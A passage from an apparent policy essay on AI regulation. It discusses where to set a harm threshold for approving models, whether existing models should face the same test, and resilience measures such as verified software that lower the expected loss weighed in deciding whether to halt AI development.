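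Drafters can limit both problems by reserving the threshold for harms that nobody could undo and leaving lost jobs and business to ordinary law. They should also make existing models pass the same test as new ones, because an exemption would mainly protect incumbents, as with old dam permits.

### Protection that doesn't block anything

Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. By resilience they mean, roughly, society's ability to absorb harm and recover. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that doesn't depend on restricting access to AI. Verified software, for example, makes an attack less damaging whether the attacker uses an approved model, a stolen one or none at all, and nobody has to give up a useful system to get it.

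In the voting calculation, resilience reduces L, the loss from a false approval, and so lowers the threshold that an assembly needs. Resilience can reduce the loss from cyberattacks and many other dangers, but not from extinction, although secure power grids and laboratories could stop some disasters before they caused it. Governments could do part of this work during a halt. If a year spent securing laboratories cut the risk of extinction by 0.075 points, it would justify the delay just as well as a year of research on the AI itself. But much of this work could be done without a halt, and that part doesn't help justify the delay.
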